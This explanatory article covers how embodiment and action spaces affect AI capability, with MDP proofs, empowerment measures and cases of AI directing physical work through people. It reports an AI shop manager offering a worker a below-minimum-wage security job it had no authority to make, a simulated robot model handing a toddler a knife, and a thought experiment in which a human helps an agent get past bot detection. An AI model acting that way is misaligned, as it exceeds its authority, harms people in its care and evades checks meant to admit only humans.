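# How embodiment and physical action affect what an AI system can do and how general it is

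## What an action space is and what counts as a body

In artificial intelligence, a system is embodied if it senses and acts through sensors and actuators (the parts that move or otherwise act) located in an environment. A warehouse robot is embodied, but a chatbot that receives and returns typed text is not. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much this difference matters, and in particular about whether a system without a body must be less able or less general. Generality here means the breadth of tasks and environments in which a system performs well.

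*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) describes two broad camps. Functionalists treat intelligence as information processing that could run on any substrate, a view that goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on symbol-manipulating programs in the 1970s. Proponents of embodied cognition argue that an intelligent agent has to deal with the real world, because symbols get their meaning from it. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, seemed to support the functionalist view because they acquired broad abilities without bodies. Engineers have now begun using the same models to control robots, which gives both camps new evidence to examine.

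### The perception-action loop

An agent is anything that repeatedly senses an environment and acts on it. The environment is whatever lies outside the agent and can affect what it senses or respond to what it does. Ma and Narayanan describe this exchange as a perception-action loop, in which the agent receives input signals and produces output signals that influence its next inputs.

A thermostat has observations, an action space, a policy and a goal. It observes the temperature of the room. An action space is the set of outputs a system can send to its environment at each step, and the thermostat's contains two actions, heater on and heater off. Its policy, the rule that picks an action based on past observations, is to turn the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Its goal is a state of the environment, a room at about 20 degrees, though here the goal really belongs to whoever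 set the dial.

In symbols, let *A* be the action space and *s*ₜ the state of the environment at step *t*. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, which usually reveals only part of *s*ₜ. Its history is *h*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ). The policy π gives each action *a* in *A* a probability π(*a* | *h*ₜ), from which the agent draws its action *a*ₜ. The environment then moves to state *s*ₜ₊₁ with probability *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and yields the next observation. A goal can be a set *G* of states that the agent should bring about, or a score that ranks states from better to worse.

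The policy takes the whole history as its input because many tasks need memory. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics gives the example of a robot carrying a plate from the dining table to the dishwasher. Rooms and objects keep leaving the camera's view, so the robot needs a lasting representation of the home.

A better policy chooses better from *A* but adds no actions to it. Having more actions in *A* also does not necessarily mean that a system can accomplish more. The thermostat has only two outputs but can warm the room, which a language model cannot do even though it picks each word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of many thousands.

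### Embodied, situated, grounded

Embodiment is different from being situated, which means acting in a changing environment and responding to it, though people often confuse the two. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks distinguished them using two machines. An airline reservation system is situated because it handles thousands of requests per second and its responses vary as its database changes. It has no body, though, because it deals with the world only by sending and receiving messages. An industrial spray-painting robot of that period was embodied, since it had a physical extent and its control routines had to correct for gravity and for noise in the system. But it was not situated, because it did not perceive the shape of the object in front of it and went through a pre-programmed series of movements.

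A web agent, a program that reads pages, fills in forms and buys things, belongs in the same category as the reservation system. Brooks wanted AI research to rest on mobile robots. Oren Etzioni's reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and cheaper ones for systematic experiments. His argument holds if the aim is to study agents that cope with change, but it leaves open whether software agents can do everything a robot can.

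Embodiment also comes in degrees. In another wording of Brooks's definitions, reproduced on a Brown University course page, an embodied creature experiences the world at least partly through the world's influence on its body. A more specialised kind of embodiment requires the whole creature to be contained in that body. A robot whose controlling model runs in a distant data centre meets the first condition but not the second. Some researchers also count virtual embodiment, which is a simulated body in a simulated space, but Ma and Narayanan reserve the word "embodiment" for presence in the physical world. Here, "embodiment" means the physical kind unless preceded by "virtual".

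Grounding is the link between symbols and the things outside them that they stand for. It differs from embodiment in that it concerns what symbols mean rather than what equipment a system has. If a program's entry "seat 14C: taken" reliably changes when somebody books that seat, the entry has at least some link to a fact outside the program, even though the program has no limbs. Ma and Narayanan hold that embodiment brings grounding with it but that a system can have grounding without embodiment. Others think that only a body can supply grounding, a dispute that is part of the question of how intelligence is learned. The claim that embodiment brings grounding seems too hasty, because the spray-painting robot has a body but uses no symbols whose meaning anyone would ask about.

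Running on a physical computer does not make a program embodied. Ma and Narayanan answer the objection that it does by arguing that a computation does not depend on its hardware, since the program gives the same result on another machine. They are right about the result, but the definition of embodiment gives a simpler answer. The program is not embodied because the hardware does not serve it as a sensor or an actuator. For example, a server running a language model warms the building, but the model does not select the warmth as an output, and no sensor reports the building's temperature back to it.

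### From text to robots

Four kinds of system recur in the argument over bodies.

| System | What it can sense | What it can change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only language model | The text in its input | The text it returns |
| Language model with software tools | Text, files, web pages, the results of programs it runs | Files, databases, online accounts, any software that accepts its commands |
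| Agent with a simulated body | Simulated camera images, contacts and joint positions | The state of the simulation |
| Robot | Camera images, joint positions and forces in an actual room | The place and condition of objects within its reach |

The last column covers only what a system can change directly. Indirectly, a text-only model can change a great deal if a reader follows its advice, and a model with tools can pay people to lift things. Ma and Narayanan imagine such an agent earning money online, with a cooperative human who follows its instructions to transfer funds and get past bot detection.

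The same neural network can be part of all four systems, and its behaviour may change when the loop around it changes. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When controlling the simulated robot, they often misread their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it would happen in homes. But the results show that a model's good answers about a situation are weak evidence that it will act well in that situation, even when its body is only virtual.

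Describing a robot's action space also requires saying where the system ends. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a project from Stanford and Caltech in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra runs a small humanoid. Astra calls on five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and specifies what should happen and where. A laptop then works out how the arm moves. The model's own action space is the five skills and their settings, while the action space of the model, laptop and robot combined is motor commands. Both descriptions are correct, but anyone comparing two systems has to draw that boundary in the same place for both.

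### Coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen

One household task, making coffee, can be used to compare the four. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) recounts that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in a July 2007 PC World interview that no robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Others turned this forecast into a test. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* reports that "The Wozniak Test" was proposed at a gathering that was looking for tasks a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded program could not. According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak later challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his own house. In MIRI's version, the robot has to identify the coffee machine, figure out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cabinet. These steps require general knowledge of kitchens, perception of this particular kitchen, and physical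 handling of what is in it.

A text-only model can explain how to make coffee with a cafetière, an espresso machine or a jar of instant coffee, but it cannot find out which of these a particular house contains or pour the coffee.

Such a model can do somewhat more when a person follows its directions and sends back photographs. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, the blogger philh describes trying this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a London flat. The model labelled a blue Thermos mug as a French press, and cocoa powder as instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee stood beside it. Water went into a saucepan because no photograph had yet shown the kettle. Philh did end up with coffee, though he admits to helping several times. Somebody who walks around can look at things with little effort, but the model received only the stills it requested. On his way to take one of them, philh passed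 the kitchen door, which a person searching for the kitchen would have noticed.

Readers who repeated the exercise got mixed results. One reported that GPT 5.5 finished in six minutes with one arguable mistake, and another that Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes. A third saw two later Claude models fail, one of which directed its helper to the wrong button and then concluded that the espresso machine was broken. The kitchens and the helpers' patience varied, so these reports can't be used to rank the models, but they do suggest that some current systems can direct the task from photographs.

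Software tools let the model look up the coffee machine's manual, if it can identify the machine. They also let it order a cup from a café, but delivered coffee doesn't pass the test. If the machine is online, the model may be able to switch it on, but somebody still has to put in the water and the coffee.

An agent with a simulated body can find a simulated mug, press simulated buttons and practise as often as its engineers like, but it cannot fill a real mug. Simulating an unfamiliar kitchen also requires measurements of that kitchen. In HomeBody, the robot collects them by first walking around with cameras and a laser scanner. The system then builds a digital copy of the room and uses it as a memory of where things are.

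Only the robot can take the test as stated, and each public demonstration so far has covered only part of it. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs watched a wheeled robot called Memo fill and tamp an espresso machine's filter, lock it in, place a cup and start the brew, but the demonstration began at the countertop. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* presents a robot that prepares coffee in a busy kitchen. HomeBody worked in a kitchen that was new to it, where it gathered up bags of coffee and threw out spoiled milk, but its developers have shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. Figure, a Californian company, took its humanoid into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, but not to make coffee. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* gives the company's own figure of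 56% for tasks completed from start to finish.

### Reach, test, learning, definition

"AI needs a body" can mean at least four things.

- The reach claim: physical action widens the set of goals a system can achieve.
- The test claim: physical action lets a system check facts it could not otherwise check.
- The learning claim: a system can acquire general intelligence only through a body.
- The definition claim: a system without physical competence should not be called generally intelligent.

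The spray-painting robot shows how the first can hold without the second. It can coat a car door, which no chatbot can do by itself, and it has no means of checking whether the paint landed. Now take an instrument that can only warm a strip of metal by one degree and measure the strip's length. It can find out how fast the metal expands, a fact that it could not get by waiting in a room of constant temperature, and it can achieve almost nothing else. (It does need a little reach, enough to warm the strip.)

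Ma and Narayanan reject the learning claim. They count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience, and they argue that a purely digital agent could have all four. They also reject the definition claim, because they deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. But they concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire that intuition, and the internet agent they imagine has to ask a human for help with things it can't do itself. Their position is therefore compatible with the reach claim.

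The coffee test differs from the definition claim, though the two are easy to confuse. MIRI suggests that a robot able to pass the test should perhaps count as generally intelligent, which treats passing as sufficient. Under the definition claim, physical competence is necessary, so a system that could do every desk job but no housework would not qualify.

Someone can also hold either the learning claim or the definition claim without the other. A person may believe that general intelligence can develop only in a body and still consider someone with total paralysis generally intelligent. An engineer may say that a generally intelligent system must be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and accept a robot that can do this even if its software learned entirely from text, video and simulation.

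## How a larger action space widens the goals a system can achieve

A robot can carry a mug across a room and a chatbot can't, so it may seem too obvious to need an argument that physical action widens the set of goals a system can achieve. But a robot that drops every mug achieves no more than the chatbot does. The reach claim rests on three premises, which need different kinds of support:

1. Some states of the world need physical actions: none of the system's other actions would bring them about.
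2. Optional extra actions never shrink the reachable set, meaning all the states of the world that a system could bring about with its actions from where it starts.
3. The system can find and execute the new actions.

When a state can be reached only through physical actions, a body that supplies those actions adds the state to the system's reachable set. The set loses no states, because the system keeps the actions it already had. This describes what the system could do if it chose perfectly. In practice, what it achieves depends on its effective action space, the part of its action space that it can use reliably to bring about chosen results. No proof can settle how large that part is, and the relevant evidence is the success rates of actual robots.

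Whether a system needs physical actions to reach a state depends on its surroundings. The first premise is strongest where no person or machine will act on the system's behalf, as in an empty house with no connected appliances.

The argument that a larger action space widens the goals a system can achieve also doesn't depend on what the system understands. Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, argue that language models struggle with physical reasoning and real-time adaptation because they cannot perceive or act. Their claim is about understanding. They support it with a review of earlier work, and the models they discuss, such as GPT-4.5, are no longer current. The argument about action space would hold even if they were wrong, because a language model with a flawless grasp of physics still couldn't lift a kettle by itself.

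### Why optional actions cannot lower the best result

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step in an uncertain world. It has the states and transition probabilities *P* of the perception-action loop, a set *A*(*s*) of actions available in each state *s*, and a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in that state. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also gives each state its own set of available actions. For example, a kitchen robot can pour only while it is holding the kettle. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The system sees the whole state, so its policy π needs no memory.

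The value of a policy is the total reward it yields on average, with later rewards counting for less:

*V*π(*s*) = expected value of *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …, starting from *s*₀ = *s*,

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The best attainable value *V*\*(*s*) is the maximum of *V*π(*s*) over all policies, or, as *Dynamic Programming* (2024) puts it, the most lifetime value that feasible behaviour can extract from that state. When there are finitely many states and actions, a single policy attains this maximum from every state at once, a classical result that *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) restates.

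Now take a process *M* and build a second process *M*′ by adding actions. Every *A*′(*s*) contains the old *A*(*s*), and the old actions keep their transition probabilities and rewards. Any policy π for *M* is also a policy for *M*′, namely one that gives each new action a probability of zero. A system following π passes through the same states with the same probabilities in both processes and collects the same rewards, so π has the same value in both. The policies of *M*′ therefore include every policy of *M* at its old value, and usually others. Since the maximum over a collection is at least as large as the maximum over any part of it,

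*V*′\*(*s*) ≥ *V*\*(*s*) for every state *s*.

The proof does not depend on any feature of the reward, so the result holds for every reward function, however harmful the new actions are. It also applies to reachability. If the reward is 1 on first entering a set of goal states *G* and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, then the value of a policy is the probability that it ever reaches *G*. Extra actions cannot lower the highest such probability, so any state that was reachable before remains reachable.

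Adding actions does not always raise the best value. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) proves that the best value stays the same if each new action behaves like a random mixture of actions already available in that state. For example, a button that tosses a coin between "left" and "right" adds nothing, because a policy can get the same result without the button by tossing a coin between the two.

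For a less artificial case from robot motion planning, LaValle (2020), in *Reachable set*, considers a point moving on a plane. If it can move in any direction, it can reach the whole plane, even with a speed limit. If it can only move rightwards, it can reach only the half of the plane to its right, and if it must also move upwards, only a quarter. In *Time-limited reachable set*, LaValle (2020) compares a car that only drives forward with one that also has a reverse gear. The car with reverse can get everywhere the other can in the same time, because adding a gear removes no action. On an endless empty surface, the forward-only car can also eventually reach any position and heading by driving round part of a circle, then straight, then round part of another circle, so reverse adds nothing to what is reachable in unlimited time and space. Reverse helps when time or space is limited, as in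 parallel parking. Household robots normally face deadlines and walls, so the reachable set for unlimited time can understate what an actuator adds.

### When an extra option does harm

The proof requires that old actions keep their effects. An arm bolted onto a wheeled robot adds weight, drains the battery and may stop the robot from fitting through a doorway. The robot then gains new actions but loses some old ones. The new actions must also be optional, which excludes reflexes that fire automatically.

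More often, the system chooses badly. The best attainable value is a maximum over policies, so a system that doesn't find the best policy can do worse with more options than with fewer. In the simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a model could bring a toddler a knife only because it controlled something that could carry one. The extra actions made the actual outcome much worse, although the best possible outcome was no worse than before.

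Extra options can hurt even a system that chooses perfectly if other people can see those options and plan around them. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes an environment that responds only to the actions a system takes. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. *Strategic moves and commitment* describes a player who rips out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other driver now does best to swerve, so the player who gave up the option to swerve wins.

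Some made-up payoffs show how much having a steering wheel can hurt a driver. Both drivers score 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores +1. When both have wheels, there is one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by changing alone) in which the drivers behave alike. Each swerves with 90% probability and scores −0.1 on average. A driver who has visibly thrown away the wheel scores +1. The game also has two equilibria in which only one driver swerves. In one of these, the same driver scores +1 with the wheel still attached, so having the wheel doesn't always hurt.

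In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel changes the effect of going straight. Going straight used to risk a crash, but it leads to a clear road once the other driver has seen the wheel go. If nobody saw it, the player would gain nothing. Other people's reactions could also reduce what a robot can achieve after it gains a stronger arm, for example if its owner worried about the arm's strength and locked the robot out of the nursery.

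According to the LessWrong page *how often does taking away options help*, removing one of a player's options raises that player's own payoff in some small games, usually less than a third, and raises the other player's payoff in about half. Abstract games may not resemble a robot's dealings with people, so the figures suggest only that cases where fewer options help aren't rare.

### Counting goals in a kitchen

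The more of its environment a system controls, the more outcomes it can bring about. In a simple model of a kitchen, the light, coffee machine and tap are each on or off, and the cupboard door and window are each open or shut. If any combination of these five settings is possible, and whatever the system doesn't control stays as it is, then a system that controls *k* of them can bring about 2*ᵏ* configurations of the kitchen.

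A goal may cover only some of the five facts, as when somebody wants the light on and the tap off and doesn't care about the rest. If the requirement for each fact can be "on", "off" or "either", there are 3⁵ = 243 possible goals. A system can meet any of these three requirements for a fact it controls, but only "either" or the current value for a fact it doesn't. A system that controls *k* of the facts can therefore achieve 3*ᵏ* × 2⁵⁻*ᵏ* goals.

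| System | Facts it controls | Reachable configurations | Attainable goals, out of 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model, nobody at home | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Model with tools, connected to the light and the coffee machine | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Robot that can operate everything | 5 | 32 | 243 |

The 32 goals in the first row are the ones the kitchen satisfies before the model acts, so it would be odd to credit the model with achieving them.

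These figures assume that each device can be set independently of the others. If the coffee machine lost power whenever the light was off, 8 of the 32 configurations would be impossible, which would leave the robot with 24.

The count depends even more on which facts describe the state. Replacing the light switch with a dimmer that has ten settings raises the connected model's count from 4 to 20 and the robot's from 32 to 160, even though a dimmer is no more useful to someone who only wants light to cook by. If the state includes the text on a screen, a chatbot that can write any string of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can reach 10⁴⁰ configurations, which by this measure puts it ahead of any robot that can't write.

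Counts of reachable configurations therefore can't rank two systems in general, but they can when one system can reach everything the other can. A robot that can also write everything the chatbot writes, with the same effects, reaches at least as many configurations as the chatbot, however coarsely or finely the world is described. The claim about reach needs only this kind of comparison, because it compares a system with the same system plus a body.

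### Empowerment

Counting configurations is straightforward if each action's result is certain, but robots' actions often fail. Empowerment is a measure that handles both cases. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because they value being prepared.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed the measure in 2005. They treat an agent's surroundings as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The message going in is a sequence of actions, and the message coming out is the state that the agent's sensors register afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, in other words the largest amount of information about the actions that could show up in the later state. For *n* steps,

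*E*ₙ = max *I*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ ; *s*ₙ₊₁),

where the maximum runs over all the ways of assigning probabilities to action sequences. *I* is mutual information: the uncertainty about the later state, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which actions the agent took. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

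If the result of every action is certain, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum then occurs when all reachable states are equally likely, and empowerment equals log₂ of their number. The three systems in the kitchen would have 0, 2 and 5 bits of empowerment if they could sense the five facts.

In Klyubin and colleagues' first example, an agent on an open grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many end in the same place. The agent can finish on its starting cell, any of the 4 cells one move away, or any of the 8 cells two moves away. That makes 13 cells, or log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In general, the agent can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells in *n* steps.

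Adding a sixth action that flips a lamp from anywhere on the grid raises the number of outcomes from 13 to 18, or 4.17 bits. The agent can still reach its 13 cells with the lamp unchanged. If it flips the lamp once, it has one step left and can finish on any of 5 cells with the lamp changed. Flipping twice leaves the agent and the lamp as they started, which is already counted. The flip adds only 0.47 bits because it uses one of the agent's two steps. If the agent could set the lamp without using a step, the outcomes would double from 13 to 26, adding a full bit.

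#### Affordances

Klyubin and colleagues took their perspective from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that animals and people see places in terms of what they can perceive and do there. In Gibson's sense, an affordance is a possibility for action that something offers a particular creature. A kettle's handle affords lifting to a robot with a suitable gripper, but not to a camera on a shelf.

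Empowerment measures, in bits, how many different outcomes an agent can produce and perceive within a given number of steps. When Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on a grid with a box it could push and perceive, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, or from 61 outcomes to roughly 220. A box that couldn't be moved got in the agent's way and lowered empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. In a maze of 100 cells, five steps gave between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, or 11 reachable cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. The agent had the same five actions throughout, so these differences came from its surroundings. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) note that empowerment jumps when an object that the agent can manipulate comes within the number of steps under consideration. A gripper therefore widens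 what a system can achieve much less in an empty room than in a kitchen, where there are many objects to manipulate.

#### What the measure leaves out

In the pushable-box example, an agent that couldn't sense the box scored 5.93 bits everywhere, as though the box weren't there. Salge and colleagues point out that the sensor lets the agent distinguish more states of the world, but not create more. Similarly, an agent on the grid that couldn't see the lamp would still have only 3.70 bits after acquiring the switch. Empowerment as originally defined depends on both the ability to change things and the ability to notice the change. This is a problem for measuring reach, because a spray-painting robot with no sensors would have an empowerment of zero however many cars it painted. Measuring from the actions to the state of the world as an outside observer would record it avoids this problem.

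Someone still has to choose which parts of that state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by using a matrix to select the components an agent seeks to control. The result therefore still depends on how the state is described, as it did in the kitchen example.

Unreliable actions lower a system's empowerment. If a robot tries to leave a lamp either on or off but gets the opposite result 10% of the time, its empowerment over the lamp is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a robot that never fails. At a 50% failure rate, empowerment is zero because the lamp's final state doesn't depend on what the robot tried to do. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small simulated world where actions can slip. Empowerment collapsed as noise increased and repairs required more resources, and it rose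 steadily with a skill setting that reduced slipping. The simulation is far simpler than a real environment, but it shows that a system can achieve more without new actuators by getting better at using the ones it has.

Capacity in bits also differs somewhat from goals achieved. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares empowerment with log₂ *N*, the information needed to identify one of *N* equally likely goals, and notes that any capacity describes what is possible over many repeated uses. The robot with 0.53 bits still leaves the lamp in the wrong state one evening in ten. The paper also lets each action depend on everything observed so far, whereas most earlier work fixed the whole sequence of actions in advance. Salge and colleagues mention an example in which such feedback increased empowerment. The version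 with feedback is the natural one for robots, which can tighten their grip when they sense a mug slipping.

### What extra actions cost

A larger action space gives a system more to search through. With five actions, there are 5¹⁰ ten-step sequences, or about 9.8 million. With six, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60.5 million. On the grid, adding the lamp switch as a sixth action therefore multiplies the number of sequences by more than six, but it slightly less than doubles the number of outcomes, from 221 to 402. The gap widens on longer tasks, and at twenty steps six actions give 38 times as many sequences as five.

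For a robot, each attempt takes time. Trying every ten-step sequence at one second per step would take about 3 years with five actions to choose from and about 19 years with six, not counting the time to put everything back between attempts. Robots also have far more than six actions. An arm with seven joints, each of which can turn forward, turn back or hold still, has 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations at every step and almost 4.8 million over two steps.

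A sensible system doesn't try every sequence of actions. If the agent on the grid knows how its actions work, it can record the states it has found and explore each one only once. To find every outcome of ten steps, it then has to consider about 900 state-action pairs without the lamp switch and about 2,000 with it. The full list of sequences matters when the system doesn't know in advance which are equivalent, as with a new tool or an unfamiliar machine. Salge and colleagues describe another shortcut, by Anthony and co-workers, that examines all the short sequences, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment and extends only those, but it can discard a sequence whose early steps look unpromising.

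Engineers also reduce the search by bundling movements into skills, like the five in HomeBody. Five skills allow 25 possible two-skill plans, ignoring the settings for each skill. The skills add nothing to the reachable set, since the robot could in principle produce the same movements joint by joint, but a real planner may be unable to open a drawer without them. Skills chosen in advance can also leave out movements that an unusual task needs, so a planner that can use only those skills may reach fewer goals.

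The difficulty of search explains why the third premise is the hard one, but it doesn't refute the claim that optional actions cannot lower the best attainable value. A system that uses a simple body well can achieve more than one that has barely learned to control a complex body.

### Representing, pursuing, achieving and verifying a goal

"The system can have this goal" is ambiguous, and some disagreements about bodies come from reading it in different ways.

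Representing a goal means being able to describe or recognise the goal state. A text-only model can represent a full mug of coffee, and also the Moon in a different orbit, which no robot could bring about. Adding a body to a model doesn't immediately change which goals it can represent. The learning claim concerns whether the model could have acquired its concepts without a body.

Pursuing a goal means choosing actions because they are expected to bring it closer. Philh's assistant pursued the goal of a cup of coffee by asking for photographs and giving directions. A body adds ways to pursue a goal, but a system can still pursue a goal outside its reachable set and fail.

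A system achieves a goal when its actions bring about the goal state. The claim that a larger action space widens the goals a system can achieve uses this sense of "achieve", and here the body makes a direct difference. A system can achieve a goal without pursuing it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps a lamp's foot switch turns the light on without choosing to. A count of the states a system can reach therefore doesn't show whether it would bring them about on request.

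Verifying a goal means checking whether the desired state holds, which takes sensors, but they needn't be attached to anything that moves. A fixed camera can confirm that a mug is full even though it can't fill it. A mobile body helps when the thing to be checked is out of view or when the system has to act on an object to check it, for example by lifting an opaque coffee jar to feel whether it is empty.

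## Physical action through people and connected machines

An AI system without a body can still get a floor mopped if it can hire a cleaner. This is indirect physical action, which means changing the physical world through people, hired services or connected machines. Such cases challenge the premise that some states of the world need physical actions. Somebody or something must still push the mop, but the system may not need a body of its own.

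The model of a system acting step by step already covers this if the helper counts as part of the environment. Suppose the system sends a message *m* while the world is in state *s*, and the helper responds with physical action *b* with probability *H*(*b* | *s*, *m*). The world then moves to state *s*′ with probability

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *m*) = Σ *H*(*b* | *s*, *m*) · *Q*(*s*′ | *s*, *b*), summed over all *b*,

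where *Q* describes what the helper's actions do to the world. *H* depends on whether the helper understands the message and agrees to it. If none of the helper's actions leads to *s*′, no message does either, so the system's reachable set grows only as far as the helper's own reach. If the helper refuses everything, it doesn't grow at all.

### Routes from a message to a physical change

The simplest way for an AI system to act physically is to instruct a person, which requires only text and someone willing to read it. The London blogger's assistant did this when it directed him around his kitchen.

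An AI system with money and an account to pay from can buy services from people who have no other reason to help it. The service may also send a machine instead of a person. Tau Robotics, for example, charges $30 an hour for humanoid robots that vacuum floors, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash, according to *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots to clean* (Broderick, 2026).

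An AI system can use connected equipment without having to persuade someone each time, but the equipment can do only what its makers built it to do. Automated laboratories, in which AI systems run physical experiments, also depend on connected equipment.

A system can also write software for a machine. The program then runs on the machine's own processor and can react to sensor readings without waiting for the system that wrote it.

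The boundary between a connected machine and a body is blurred. A model that has lasting control of a coffee machine and can read its temperature has a sensor and an actuator, so it is embodied in a very small way. Whether the machine counts as a body matters little for the claim about reach, because it adds the same actions either way. Hired people are a clearer case of indirect action, since they decide their own movements.

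### Does a cooperative human replace a body or lend one?

Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment is an extreme case of the first of these routes. Their digital agent runs on a server, keeps files as its memory and writes code to make its own tools. A cooperative human sets its goals, answers its questions and carries out its direct instructions, but the agent has to come up with all the ideas. In their example of earning money online, the agent sells code fixes, data processing and small software products, and works out which earns most. The human handles money transfers, identity checks and bot detection. Ma and Narayanan assume that computing power and energy cost almost nothing, and argue that such an agent, implemented optimally, could complete arbitrarily complex tasks as capably as the human.

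They use the example to support their view that intelligence doesn't require a body, and for that purpose it is fair to include a helper who contributes no ideas. But the comparison also makes the human's capability the ceiling on what the agent can achieve. That capability includes physical tasks, such as pouring a glass of water, that the agent couldn't do without the human's hands.

Making money online obscures this, because it involves hardly any physical action. In this example, the agent mostly uses the human's identity and bank account. Websites that block bots are meant to admit only humans, so a robot would probably be blocked too. To get a floor mopped, the agent would need a person or a machine to do the physical work.

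Physical tasks also make it harder for the human to only follow instructions. When an agent tells a person to "pour the water into the cup", it supplies the plan, but the person must choose the grip, the angle and the moment to stop. Ma and Narayanan discuss tacit knowledge, Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge from physical experience that people can't put into words. They reply that digital samples can represent continuous signals, that human senses have limited resolution anyway, and that text combined with other kinds of input conveys more than text alone. These replies concern how much information a digital agent can take in, and don't show that it could direct a person's muscle movements.

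In practice, human helpers often correct an AI system's plan instead of only following its instructions. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, relaying a CNBC report, describes a customer of the assistant company Dazzle who wanted a roof replaced, a broken window repaired and a glass tabletop bought. The software confused the two types of glass and started considering whether the tabletop would fit the window, until a human worker noticed and took over.

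The thought experiment therefore shows that an agent without a body can direct physical work, but the agent relies on another body and its skills to do so.

### Shops with human hands

*Project Vend* tested a similar arrangement. For about a month in 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model searched for suppliers, set prices and answered customers over the messaging service Slack. It was told that people at Andon Labs would restock or inspect the shop for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the model.

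The model made poor decisions about prices, and the shop lost money. The model passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and kept handing out discounts. At one point it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Apart from that episode, the problems Anthropic describes had little to do with lacking a body, since staff carried and stacked the goods.

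A second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer Claude models and gave them better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. The model had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. After an employee reported shoplifting, the model tried to recruit them as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed off when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire people.

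In the formula, *H* was close to 1 for restocking because Andon Labs had agreed to do it before the experiment began. Project Vend is thus good evidence that a model can use willing helpers, and that it gets more from them with better software. It provides little evidence about whether a model could find such helpers by itself.

In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. It posted jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Luna hired two full-time workers, but according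 to Fortune (2026) their formal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Luna therefore depends on the workers for physical tasks and on the company to employ them legally.

Andon Labs also has a café. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers. A system that can't serve coffee itself can evidently arrange for people to do so, at least with a company's backing.

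### Programming a robot dog

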